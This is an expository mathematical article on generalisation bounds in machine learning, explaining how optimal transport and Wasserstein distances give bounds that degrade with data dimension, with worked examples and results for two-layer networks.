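# Generalisation bounds, the dimension of the data, and optimal transport

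## Risk, empirical risk and the distance between a sample and its source

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Such bounds belong to statistical learning theory, which studies when learning from examples works. Many shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another as efficiently as possible, gives a bound that requires very little knowledge of the model but shrinks far more slowly when each example consists of many numbers. Much research since has looked for assumptions that restore the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate.

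### Risk and the generalisation gap

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) opens with a standard example of the generalisation problem, a table of medical records. Each record holds two biological markers and a label for whether the patient has a certain disease. A learning algorithm uses the records to produce a model that predicts the disease from the markers. A complicated enough model can match every record and still fail on the next patient, because it has fitted patterns that appear in this table only by chance.

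To make this precise, let a data point $z$ be an input together with its label. The set of all possible data points, with a distance on it, is the sample space, and $d$ is its dimension: for the medical records $d = 3$, counting the label as a number. The training sample $z_1, \dots, z_n$ consists of independent draws from a distribution $P$ that nobody knows. A loss $\ell(w, z)$ scores the model with parameters $w$ on the data point $z$, and lower is better. The risk is the expected loss on a new data point, and the empirical risk is the average loss on the training points:

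$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\ell(w, z)], \qquad \hat R_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w, z_i).$$

The risk matters to the next patient, but we can compute only the empirical risk. The generalisation gap is their difference, $R(w) - \hat R_n(w)$, and its definition assumes that new data come from the same distribution $P$ as the training data. This assumption fails if a hospital trains a model on patients at sea level and then uses it in a high-altitude city, where blood oxygen runs lower. A small generalisation gap does not protect against this problem, which is called distribution shift.

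The sample is random, so the gap is too, and any guarantee has to allow for unlucky draws. A high-probability bound holds for all training samples except a fraction $\delta$. For example, such a bound might show that the risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99 (Alquier, 2021, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*). The alternative is to bound the average gap over all possible samples. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes that bounds from information theory are usually of this kind.

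A bound on the average gap is weaker than one that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples. For a model that does not depend on the sample, the average gap is zero at every $n$ because positive and negative deviations cancel, so the average does not show how large the gap is on the sample in hand. Averaging the absolute value of the gap prevents this cancellation, but the bound it gives for a single sample is loose. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean $a$ exceeds $a/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, so at $\delta = 0.01$ the guarantee is a hundred times looser than the bound on the mean. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reserve the name "high-probability" for bounds that depend on $\delta$ only through $\ln(1/\delta)$, which is 4.6 at $\delta = 0.01$ and 9.2 at $\delta = 0.0001$.

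### One fixed model has no dimension problem

Suppose someone fixes a model before drawing the sample, and suppose its loss always lies between 0 and 1. The losses on the training points are then $n$ independent numbers whose common mean is the risk, and the question is how far an average of such numbers can stray from its mean. Wassily Hoeffding answered it in 1963. His inequality, in the form that Alquier uses, is

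$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,t n (R - \hat R_n)}\right] \le e^{\,n t^2/8} \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

The gap exceeds some threshold $s$ exactly when $e^{tn(R - \hat R_n)}$ exceeds $e^{tns}$, and by Markov's inequality the probability of that is at most $e^{nt^2/8 - tns}$. The best choice of $t$ is $4s$, which gives $e^{-2ns^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ yields the bound: with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

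$$R - \hat R_n \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{\ln(100)/20{,}000}$, or about 0.015, and quadrupling $n$ halves it. Covering deviations in both directions means replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(2/\delta)$, which raises the figure to about 0.016.

The dimension $d$ does not appear in this argument because the inequality applies only to the losses. Each loss is one number between 0 and 1, whether the data point is a single number or a photograph with a million pixels.

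### Why the inequality fails for a learned model

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to a trained model's empirical risk, because training uses the same sample to choose the model. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives an example. The input is a uniformly random number in $[0, 1]$, with label $-1$ below one half and $+1$ from one half up. The classifier memorises the training labels and returns $+1$ for every other input. Its empirical risk is 0. A new input almost surely differs from every stored one, so the classifier returns $+1$ and is wrong half the time, which makes its risk 1/2. For a classifier chosen without looking at the sample, Hoeffding's inequality would allow a gap between risk and empirical risk above 0.015 on at most one sample in a hundred at $n = 10{,}000$. For the memorising classifier, the gap is 0.5 on every sample, however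 large.

The first step fails because Hoeffding's inequality requires the $n$ losses to be independent draws with mean $R$, and the memorising classifier's training losses do not have mean $R$. Every training loss is 0, while the expected loss on a fresh point is 1/2.

Every fixed model has some unlucky samples on which it looks much better than it is, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of drawing one is small. But the unlucky samples differ from model to model. If each of 1,000 models has a 1% chance of looking too good, and we assume for simplicity that these events are independent, the chance that at least one model looks too good is above 99.99%. An algorithm that searches for low empirical risk will tend to select such a model.

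One solution is to hold some data back for testing. If the test points played no part in training, the trained model is fixed with respect to them, and the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate returns. Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, bound the average absolute gap for the same network with and without independent test data. The bound is of order $n^{-1/2}$ with independence and $n^{-1/d}$ without it, where $d$ is the sum of the input and output dimensions. They also simulated the independent case, using inputs on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions and between 250 and 5,000 samples. With the network's second layer frozen, the gap shrank roughly as $n^{-0.51}$. The drawback of held-out data is that it can't be used for training, which is a problem when examples are scarce.

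The other way out is a uniform bound, one that holds for every model in a class at once:

$$\sup_{w}\,\bigl|R(w) - \hat R_n(w)\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

The bound applies to any model that training picks, regardless of the method. It also has to exclude the memorising classifier, and a natural way to do that is to rule out discontinuous losses.

### Lipschitz losses

A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. A loss $\ell(w, z)$ takes two arguments, the model $w$ and the data point $z$, so "Lipschitz loss" is ambiguous. The loss is Lipschitz in the data if, for a given model $w$, $|\ell(w, z) - \ell(w, z')| \le L \cdot \mathrm{dist}(z, z')$ for all data points $z$ and $z'$. It is Lipschitz in the parameters if, for every data point $z$, $|\ell(w, z) - \ell(w', z)| \le L\,|w - w'|$ for all models $w$ and $w'$.

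The two constants measure different things, as a linear model with loss $|w \cdot x - y|$ shows. Moving the input from $x$ to $x'$ changes the loss by at most $|w|\,|x - x'|$, so the constant in the input is $|w|$. Moving the weights from $w$ to $w'$ changes the loss by at most $|x|\,|w - w'|$, so the constant in the parameters is $|x|$. Nguwi and Privault use the constant in the input. Under their conditions on the loss and the activation function, the loss of a two-layer network has a Lipschitz constant in the input of at most the product of the norms of its two weight matrices, and a constant of 1 in the label. *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018) assumes the loss is Lipschitz in the parameters and gets its bounds by comparing distributions over models instead of distributions over data.

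The memorising classifier fails the first condition for every $L$. Its loss is 1 on almost all inputs below one half but jumps to 0 at the isolated training inputs among them, so its slope has no finite bound.

### Distances between distributions

The empirical measure $P_n$ is the distribution that puts weight $1/n$ on each training point. The empirical risk is the expected loss under $P_n$, so the generalisation gap is the difference between the expectations of one function under $P$ and $P_n$. If $P$ and $P_n$ are close in a suitable sense, the gap must be small.

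Optimal transport supplies one such sense. Picture a distribution $\mu$ as a pile of earth that one wants to reshape into another distribution $\nu$. A coupling is a plan for doing so. Formally it is a joint distribution of a pair $(X, Y)$ in which $X$ has distribution $\mu$ and $Y$ has distribution $\nu$, and it fixes how much mass travels from each place to each other place. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical optimal transport*, define the Wasserstein distances by taking the cheapest plan:

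$$W_1(\mu, \nu) = \min_{\text{couplings}} \mathbb{E}\,|X - Y|, \qquad W_2(\mu, \nu) = \min_{\text{couplings}} \left(\mathbb{E}\,|X - Y|^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

$W_1$ is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, and $W_2$ is the smallest root mean square distance. $W_2$ gives more weight to long distances and is never smaller than $W_1$.

Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares distributions in another way. Where $\mu$ has a density with respect to $\nu$, it is

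$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\ln \frac{d\mu}{d\nu}\right],$$

and otherwise it is infinite. Only the ratio of the weights at each point enters, and how far apart the points lie makes no difference.

*Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure* (Kratsios, Neuman and Pammer, 2024) gives an example in which the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the points are, but the relative entropy does not. Let $\mu$ put all its mass at 0, and let $\nu$ put half its mass at 0 and half at $j > 0$. Any transport plan has to move half the mass a distance $j$, so $W_1 = j/2$ and $W_2 = j/\sqrt{2}$. The relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \nu)$ is $\ln(1/0.5) = \ln 2$ for every such $j$.

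| $j$ | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.07 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 707 | 0.69 |

When $P$ is continuous, the relative entropy between $P$ and $P_n$ is infinite in both directions, however large the sample. This is because $P$ gives zero probability to the training points, where $P_n$ puts all its weight, so neither distribution has a density with respect to the other. $W_1$, by contrast, is small whenever one distribution can be turned into the other by moving all its mass a short distance. Relative entropy is still useful, because for some distributions a transport-cost inequality bounds the Wasserstein distance by a constant times the square root of the relative entropy.

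### Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality

$W_1$ has a second description, in terms of functions instead of plans:

$$W_1(\mu, \nu) = \sup_{f \text{ is 1-Lipschitz}} \bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\mu} f - \mathbb{E}_{\nu} f\bigr).$$

This is Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality. For any coupling $(X, Y)$ of $\mu$ and $\nu$ and any 1-Lipschitz $f$, the difference $\mathbb{E}_\mu f - \mathbb{E}_\nu f$ equals $\mathbb{E}[f(X) - f(Y)]$, which is at most $\mathbb{E}|X - Y|$. Choosing the coupling that minimises $\mathbb{E}|X - Y|$ shows that the difference is at most $W_1$. It is harder to prove that some 1-Lipschitz function attains $W_1$; Chewi and colleagues give a proof.

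For example, let $\mu$ put weight 1/2 on each of the points 0 and 4, and let $\nu$ put weight 1/2 on each of 1 and 3. Carrying 0 to 1 and 4 to 3 moves all the mass a distance of 1, so $W_1 \le 1$. (Carrying 0 to 3 and 4 to 1 would move it a distance of 3.) The function $f(x) = |x - 2|$ is 1-Lipschitz, and its expectation is 2 under $\mu$ and 1 under $\nu$, so $W_1 \ge 1$. Together the two bounds give $W_1 = 1$. The function $f(x) = x$ is also 1-Lipschitz, but it gives only $W_1 \ge 0$ because both distributions have mean 2. In the earlier example, with mass at 0 and $j$, the function $f(x) = -x$ gives the matching lower bound, because its expectations are 0 and $-j/2$, which differ by $j/2$.

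### The gap is at most L times W1

Now let $f$ be a loss. If $\ell(w, \cdot)$ is $L$-Lipschitz in the data, then dividing it by $L$ makes it 1-Lipschitz, and duality applied to $P$ and $P_n$ gives

$$\bigl|R(w) - \hat R_n(w)\bigr| = \bigl|\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\ell(w, \cdot) - \mathbb{E}_{P_n}\ell(w, \cdot)\bigr| \le L \cdot W_1(P, P_n).$$

The absolute value costs nothing, because $-f$ is Lipschitz whenever $f$ is.

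Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, this one holds for every sample, so it contains no $\delta$. Its right-hand side depends on the model only through $L$, so it covers all $L$-Lipschitz losses at once, whether the model was fixed in advance or fitted to the same points. The number of parameters affects the bound only through $L$.

Nguwi and Privault apply this step to their two-layer network. If the product of its weight norms is $K$, the constant for the input and label together is $\sqrt{1 + K^2}$, so a network with $K = 3$ has a gap of at most about $3.2 \cdot W_1(P, P_n)$. Training determines $K$, so they need a separate argument to limit it. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) applies the same inequality to the vectors that a layer inside the network computes from the inputs, with $W_1$ measured between distributions of those vectors.

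By the harder half of duality, the largest gap among all $L$-Lipschitz functions equals $L \cdot W_1(P, P_n)$ for each sample, so someone who knows only that the loss is $L$-Lipschitz cannot improve the inequality. However, training may never produce such a worst-case loss.

The usefulness of the bound therefore depends on the size of $W_1(P, P_n)$. For data in a bounded region, this distance tends to zero as the sample grows. But mass has to be moved between the $n$ points of $P_n$ and a distribution $P$ that may fill a $d$-dimensional space. How small is the distance for a sample of realistic size?

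## How the dimension enters: the worst Lipschitz loss for a given sample

Suppose $P$ is the uniform distribution on a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm). With a sample of a million points, $W_1(P, P_n)$ is at least 0.43 wherever the points lie. This is large, because no two points of the cube are more than 1 apart. An explicit loss function gives this lower bound.

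### The distance to the nearest training point

For a given sample, let

$$f(z) = \min_{i}\, \mathrm{dist}(z, z_i)$$

be the distance from $z$ to the nearest training point. This function is zero on the whole sample. It is also 1-Lipschitz: if $z_j$ is the training point nearest to $z'$, then

$$f(z) \le \mathrm{dist}(z, z_j) \le \mathrm{dist}(z, z') + f(z'),$$

and the same holds with $z$ and $z'$ exchanged. As a loss, $f$ has empirical risk 0, and its risk is the average distance from a new data point to the nearest training point. By duality, $W_1(P, P_n)$ is at least that average.

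A model has this loss if, for example, every true label is 0, the loss is the absolute error, and the model returns the distance from its input to the nearest training input. The model is right on every training input and wrong almost everywhere else. It is a continuous version of the memorising classifier, and the Lipschitz condition allows it.

How large is the risk? In the maximum norm, the points within distance $r$ of a training point form a cube of side $2r$ and volume $(2r)^d$. The $n$ cubes around the training points therefore cover a volume of at most $n(2r)^d$. Choosing $r = \tfrac12 (2n)^{-1/d}$ makes this exactly 1/2, so at least half of the unit cube lies at distance $r$ or more from every training point. For uniform data this gives

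$$\mathbb{E}_P f \;\ge\; \frac{r}{2} \;=\; \frac14\,(2n)^{-1/d}.$$

For $d = 100$, the right-hand side is about 0.22 at $n = 10^6$ and still 0.19 at $n = 10^{12}$.

This count uses only one radius. Integrating over all of them nearly doubles the bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_P f = \int_0^\infty P(f > r)\,dr \;\ge\; \int_0^{\frac12 n^{-1/d}} \bigl(1 - n(2r)^d\bigr)\,dr = \frac{d}{2(d+1)}\, n^{-1/d}.$$

At $d = 100$ the bound is 0.43 for a million points and 0.38 for a trillion. It is the best possible bound of its kind, because a regular grid of $n = k^d$ points attains it. Halving the distance takes $2^d$ times as many points, or about $10^{30}$ times as many when $d = 100$.

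The argument holds for every placement of the $n$ points, so neither a lucky draw nor a careful choice of training points avoids the problem. Held-out data would reveal it, because $f$ is fixed before the new points are drawn. With 10,000 new points, Hoeffding's inequality gives the risk of $f$ to within 0.016 at 99% confidence.

### Dudley's lower bound

The cube and the uniform distribution only simplify the arithmetic. If $P$ has a density of at most $M$, a region of volume $v$ holds at most $Mv$ of the mass, and the same calculation gives $\tfrac14(2Mn)^{-1/d}$. If the density is unbounded, one can use a region that holds, say, three quarters of the mass and on which the density stays below some $M$. This changes the constant but leaves the exponent at $-1/d$.

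Richard Dudley proved the general result in 1969. He showed that the average of $W_1(P, P_n)$ is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$ for every $P$ with a density on $\mathbb{R}^d$. He also showed that for $d > 2$ it is at most of that order when the data are bounded. Weed and Bach (2019) recount his work in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*.

Weed and Bach adapt his lower bound to general metric spaces by counting balls instead of measuring volume. Suppose that, for every small $\varepsilon$, covering all but a fraction $\tau$ of the mass of $P$ takes at least $\varepsilon^{-t}$ balls of diameter $\varepsilon$. Then, for large enough $n$, every distribution on at most $n$ points lies at $W_1$ distance at least $\tfrac{\tau}{4}\, n^{-1/t}$ from $P$. This is because $n$ balls of diameter $\varepsilon = \tfrac12 n^{-1/t}$ are too few to cover all but a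 fraction $\tau$ of the mass, so a fraction $\tau$ has to travel at least $\varepsilon/2$. The exponent depends on the number of balls required to cover the data, which can be far smaller than the number of coordinates suggests if the data lie on a lower-dimensional set.

### The exact worst loss

The nearest-training-point function need not be the worst loss. To find the worst one, fix the values $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that a 1-Lipschitz loss takes on the training points. At any other point $z$ the loss is at most $a_i + \mathrm{dist}(z, z_i)$ for each $i$, and the smallest of these limits is itself a 1-Lipschitz function of $z$ with the right values on the sample. (*Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) uses the same fact, that a Lipschitz function on part of a space extends to all of it with the same constant.) Therefore

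$$W_1(P, P_n) = \max_{a_1, \dots, a_n} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\min_i \bigl(a_i + \mathrm{dist}(z, z_i)\bigr)\Bigr] - \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n a_i \right\}.$$

The search over all Lipschitz functions is now a search over $n$ numbers. Setting them all to zero gives the nearest-training-point function. In transport terms, this choice gives the average distance $P$'s mass travels when all of it moves to the nearest training point, with no limit on how much arrives at each. $W_1$ is larger because exactly $1/n$ of the mass must arrive at each training point.

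An example from Fournier and Guillin (2013), *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, shows the difference. Let $P$ put half its mass on a point $a$ and half on a point $b$. Once the sample contains both points, the nearest-training-point function has zero risk. But if 60 of 100 draws land on $a$, a tenth of the mass has to move from one point to the other, and $W_1$ is $0.1\,|a - b|$. This imbalance shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, so a bound over all Lipschitz losses can't have a better rate, even for very simple data. Fournier and Guillin point out that smoothness of $P$ does not help, because a smooth distribution supported on two separate pieces has the same problem.

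### The upper bound, scale by scale

An upper bound must account for imbalances at every scale, from those between two halves of the cube to those between neighbouring training points. Fournier and Guillin do this with a hierarchy of cells, building on a method of Dereich, Scheutzow and Schottstedt. The version here is for data in the unit cube, with distances again measured in the maximum norm.

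Cut the cube into $2^d$ cells of side 1/2, cut each of those into $2^d$ cells of side 1/4, and so on. At scale $\ell$ there are $2^{d\ell}$ cells of side $2^{-\ell}$. The transport plan corrects the imbalances from the top down. It first moves mass between the largest cells until each holds the right total, then moves mass between the subcells within each cell, and it stops at some scale $k$. Correcting scale $\ell$ moves mass only within a cell of scale $\ell - 1$, so no mass travels further than $2^{-(\ell-1)}$. What remains after the last correction sits in the right cell of side $2^{-k}$ and travels at most that far. Adding up the costs gives

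$$W_1(P, P_n) \le 2^{-k} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} 2^{-(\ell-1)} \sum_{\text{cells } F \text{ at scale } \ell} |P(F) - P_n(F)|.$$

The problem now concerns only the number of training points in each cell. That number follows a binomial distribution with mean $nP(F)$, so the average of $|P(F) - P_n(F)|$ is at most $\sqrt{P(F)/n}$. The masses $P(F)$ at one scale add up to 1, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality their $2^{d\ell}$ square roots add up to at most $2^{d\ell/2}$. The average mismatch at scale $\ell$ is therefore at most $2^{d\ell/2}/\sqrt n$, and

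$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P, P_n) \le 2^{-k} + \frac{2}{\sqrt n} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} 2^{(d/2 - 1)\ell}.$$

Each time the cells get one scale finer, the distance that mass must move halves, but the amount of mismatched mass grows by a factor of up to $2^{d/2}$. The dimension $d$ determines which effect is stronger.

In one dimension the terms of the sum shrink as the cells become finer, so the largest cells contribute the most. The sum stays bounded however many terms it has, and the total is of order $n^{-1/2}$.

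In two dimensions every scale contributes the same amount. It takes about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ scales for $2^{-k}$ to fall to $n^{-1/2}$, so the total is of order $n^{-1/2}\log n$. This bound is slightly too large for uniform data on a square, where Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády had found the exact order to be $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. Fournier and Guillin leave open whether the smaller order holds for every distribution.

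In three or more dimensions, the terms grow as the cells shrink, so the smallest cells contribute most of the sum. It is best to stop when $2^{dk}$ is about $n$, with about one training point per cell. At that scale, $2^{-k}$, the last term of the sum, and the total are all about $n^{-1/d}$. This matches the lower bound, so a random sample does as well as the best possible choice of $n$ points, up to a constant factor.

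The data need not be bounded. Fournier and Guillin divide $\mathbb{R}^d$ into shells whose radii double and apply the cell argument inside each shell. For $d \ge 3$, the rate $n^{-1/d}$ holds whenever the data have a finite moment of some order above $d/(d-1)$. That threshold is never more than 1.5, so finite variance is enough. With heavier tails, rare distant points can make the rate slower still.

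### How large the constants are

Fournier and Guillin's theorem contains a constant that depends on the dimension, but they do not say how. If it grew quickly with $d$, the bound would be worse than its exponent suggests. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, reworked the proof to make the constant explicit. For data in the unit cube with the maximum norm, the average of $W_1$ is at most $3.72\,n^{-1/3}$ for $d = 3$, $2.09\,n^{-1/5}$ for $d = 5$ and $1.98\,n^{-1/100}$ for $d = 100$, and the constant tends to 2 as $d$ grows. The table compares these upper bounds, which hold for every distribution on the cube, with the lower bound $\tfrac{d}{2(d+1)}\,n^{-1/d}$ for uniform data.

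| $d$ | Lower, $n = 10^6$ | Upper, $n = 10^6$ | Lower, $n = 10^{12}$ | Upper, $n = 10^{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0038 | 0.037 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.0017 | 0.0083 |
| 9 | 0.097 | 0.39 | 0.021 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 |

The two entries of 1 in the last row come from the diameter of the cube, since no mass ever has to move further than 1. Fournier's formula gives weaker bounds there, 1.7 and 1.5. At $d = 100$ the formula drops below 1 only when $n$ exceeds $1.98^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{29}$.

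For $d \ge 4$, Fournier estimates that the constants in the maximum norm are at most 5.6 times too large and expects the true factor to be smaller. Sharper constants could improve the middle rows of the table, but they could not make the last one useful, because the lower bound there is already 0.43.

### Counting Lipschitz functions

Learning theorists derive the same exponent another way, from the size of the class of loss functions. They measure size by a covering number, which is the number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ needed to cover the class, where the distance between two functions is the largest difference between their values.

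For $L$-Lipschitz functions on the unit cube, we can estimate this number by approximating each function on a grid. We use a grid with spacing $\varepsilon/L$, which has about $m = (L/\varepsilon)^d$ points, and round the function's value at each point to a multiple of $\varepsilon$. Between neighbouring grid points the function changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so the rounded value moves by at most two steps up or down. Once the first value is known, each further grid point therefore has at most five possible values. Two functions with the same list of rounded values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ anywhere. *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives a count of this form, with at most $(2 + 8/\eta)\,5^{m-1}$ possible lists for functions with values between $-1$ and $1$ and accuracy $\eta$. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore at most of order $(L/\varepsilon)^d$.

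It is also at least of that order. We can divide the cube into $(L/2\varepsilon)^d$ cells of side $2\varepsilon/L$ and put a pyramid of height $\varepsilon$ on each, pointing either up or down. Every combination of directions gives an $L$-Lipschitz function, so there are $2^{(L/2\varepsilon)^d}$ such functions, and any two of them differ by $2\varepsilon$ at some point.

In high dimensions these numbers are enormous even at coarse accuracy. A 100-dimensional unit cube has $2^{100}$ corners, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and any two are at distance 1 in the maximum norm, so a 1-Lipschitz function can take any combination of the values 0 and 1 at the corners. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* bases its bounds on this kind of count. It limits the number of points on which Lipschitz classifiers can realise every pattern of signs with a given margin, using the packing number of the space,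 the number of points that fit into it at a given separation.

To turn a covering number into a bound on the gap, apply Hoeffding's inequality to one function from each ball. If there are $N$ balls and the losses lie between 0 and 1, dividing the failure probability among them replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(N/\delta)$. The bound then contains a term of order $\sqrt{\ln N / n}$, plus a multiple of $\varepsilon$ for the differences within a ball. Setting $\ln N = (L/\varepsilon)^d$ and choosing the best $\varepsilon$ gives a rate of $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, which is slightly too slow. The loss comes from treating all the functions at a single accuracy. A refinement called chaining uses covers at every accuracy at once and bounds the average of the largest gap by a constant times

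$$\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \int_{\alpha}^{L} \sqrt{(L/\varepsilon)^{d}}\; d\varepsilon$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and $L$. For $d \ge 3$ the lower end of the integral dominates, the best $\alpha$ is about $L n^{-1/d}$, and the total is of the same order. For $d = 2$ the integral is a logarithm, and for $d = 1$ it stays bounded as $\alpha$ goes to zero. These are the three cases of the cell argument again, with accuracy in place of cell size.

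*Efficient Kirszbraun Extension with Applications to Regression* (2019) uses a covering estimate of this type to bound the Rademacher complexity for regression with several outputs, and the dimension in its bound is the sum of the input and output dimensions. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. To compute it, we attach a random sign to each training point, find the function in the class whose values best match the signs, and average the degree of match over all choices of signs.

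Lipschitz functions fit noise well when the training points are far apart. Let $r_i$ be the distance from $z_i$ to the nearest other training point. For any signs $\sigma_i = \pm 1$, some $L$-Lipschitz function takes the value $\sigma_i L r_i/2$ at every $z_i$, because $r_i/2 + r_j/2$ never exceeds the distance between $z_i$ and $z_j$. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at least $L/2$ times the average of the $r_i$. For a million random uniform points in the 100-dimensional unit cube, the average is about 0.65, so the complexity is at least about $0.32\,L$. (The average exceeds the 0.43 from the volume count because most of each cube around a training point lies outside the unit cube.) For a single fixed function with values between $-1$ and $1$, the average absolute match with random signs is at most 0.001.

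### The mean and the fluctuation

The upper bounds so far are on the average of $W_1(P, P_n)$ over samples. A high-probability bound must also allow for samples on which $W_1$ is larger than average, but this adds very little to the bound.

Let $D$ be the diameter of the sample space. Replacing one training point moves a mass of $1/n$ over a distance of at most $D$, so it changes $W_1(P, P_n)$ by at most $D/n$. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of independent draws that no single draw can change by much. Here it gives

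$$\Pr\bigl(W_1(P, P_n) \ge \mathbb{E}\,W_1(P, P_n) + t\bigr) \le e^{-2nt^2/D^2},$$

which Weed and Bach prove for spaces of diameter 1, along with a similar inequality for other Wasserstein distances. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and multiplying by $L$ produces a bound for all $L$-Lipschitz losses at once. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\sup_{\ell \text{ is } L\text{-Lipschitz}} |R - \hat R_n| \;\le\; L\,\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P, P_n) + L D \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

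The exponent $1/d$ appears only in the first term. The second term shrinks at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate in every dimension. In the 100-dimensional cube with a million points and $L = 1$, the first term is at least 0.43, while the second is 0.0015 at $\delta = 0.01$ and 0.0037 at $\delta = 10^{-12}$. Requiring near-certainty therefore barely increases the bound, and accepting more risk of failure would not make it useful.

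This split is harder to see in other forms of the bound. Fournier and Guillin show that for bounded data and $d \ge 3$, the probability that $W_1$ exceeds $x$ is at most $C e^{-cnx^d}$. Solving for $x$ gives $\bigl(\ln(C/\delta)/(cn)\bigr)^{1/d}$, the form that Nguwi and Privault use for their high-probability bound. This formula bounds $W_1$ itself, not its deviation from its mean, so it includes the mean. Having $\delta$ and $n$ under the same root therefore doesn't imply that the dimension slows down the confidence term as well. At $d = 100$, going from $\delta = 0.01$ to $\delta = 10^{-12}$ raises the bound by less than 2%. The split also matters for choosing how large a Wasserstein ball around $P_n$ must be to contain $P$.

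The dimension can still enter the second term through $D$. The unit cube has diameter 1 in the maximum norm, but its Euclidean diameter is $\sqrt d$, which is 10 for $d = 100$ and 1,000 for a photograph with a million pixel values between 0 and 1. The fluctuation term grows in proportion to $D$ and reaches 0.015 in the 100-dimensional example with a million points. The mean also grows, to more than 2.1 by the volume count with Euclidean balls.

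Changing the norm also changes $L$, so only the product $LD$ is meaningful. The average of the coordinates has Lipschitz constant 1 in the maximum norm and $1/\sqrt d$ in the Euclidean norm, and $LD = 1$ in both. The first coordinate has Lipschitz constant 1 in both norms, so the Euclidean version of the bound is looser by a factor of $\sqrt d$ for that function. Rescaling the data to fit in a ball of fixed radius keeps the diameter constant but increases the Lipschitz constant of any loss that depended on the original coordinates.

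### Two-layer networks

Nguwi and Privault's two bounds for two-layer networks, one with independent test data and one without, hold under fairly mild assumptions. Inputs and labels, of dimensions $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $d_{\mathrm{out}}$, each lie in a ball of radius 1. The loss and the activation function are both 1-Lipschitz and continuously differentiable. The loss is zero when the prediction equals the label, but it need not be bounded. The activation function has value 0 at 0. Training uses stochastic gradient descent from random Gaussian weights, with a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights and a learning rate of at most $1/\lambda$.

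Both results depend on the product of the norms of the two weight matrices, which sets the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the input. Nguwi and Privault bound this product before training begins by following how far each gradient step can enlarge the weights. If the second layer stays frozen at $w$ and the learning rate is a constant $\eta$, the average product after $T$ steps is at most

$$C_1 = |w|\sqrt{2 d_{\mathrm{in}}}\,(1 - \eta\lambda)^T + \frac{|w|^2}{\lambda}\bigl(1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^T\bigr).$$

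The first part is what remains of the initial weights, and the second is the most that training can add despite the penalty. With independent test data, the average absolute gap is then at most $2(1 + C_1)/\sqrt n$. The dimension affects the constant through $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{in}}}$ but does not change the rate.

Their simulation has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, $|w| = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $T = 300$. These values make $C_1$ about 13, of which more than 10 comes from the initial weights. The bound at $n = 5{,}000$ is then about 0.40. If the line they fit to the simulated gaps uses natural logarithms, it gives an actual gap of about 0.004, about a hundredth of the bound.

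When both layers train, the constant is much larger. The bound on the product of the norms grows by a factor of $(1 + (1 - \lambda)\eta)^2$ at every step, which multiplies it by more than 200 over 300 steps. With the same settings, the bound at $n = 5{,}000$ exceeds 13,000. It grows without limit as training continues, unless the learning rate falls quickly enough for its sum over all steps to stay finite. The simulated gap still shrank as $n^{-0.54}$, close to the predicted rate. The simulations therefore support the exponent for independent data and show that the constants are far too large. They also fall slightly outside the theory, because they use the ReLU activation and the absolute error, neither of which is differentiable everywhere.

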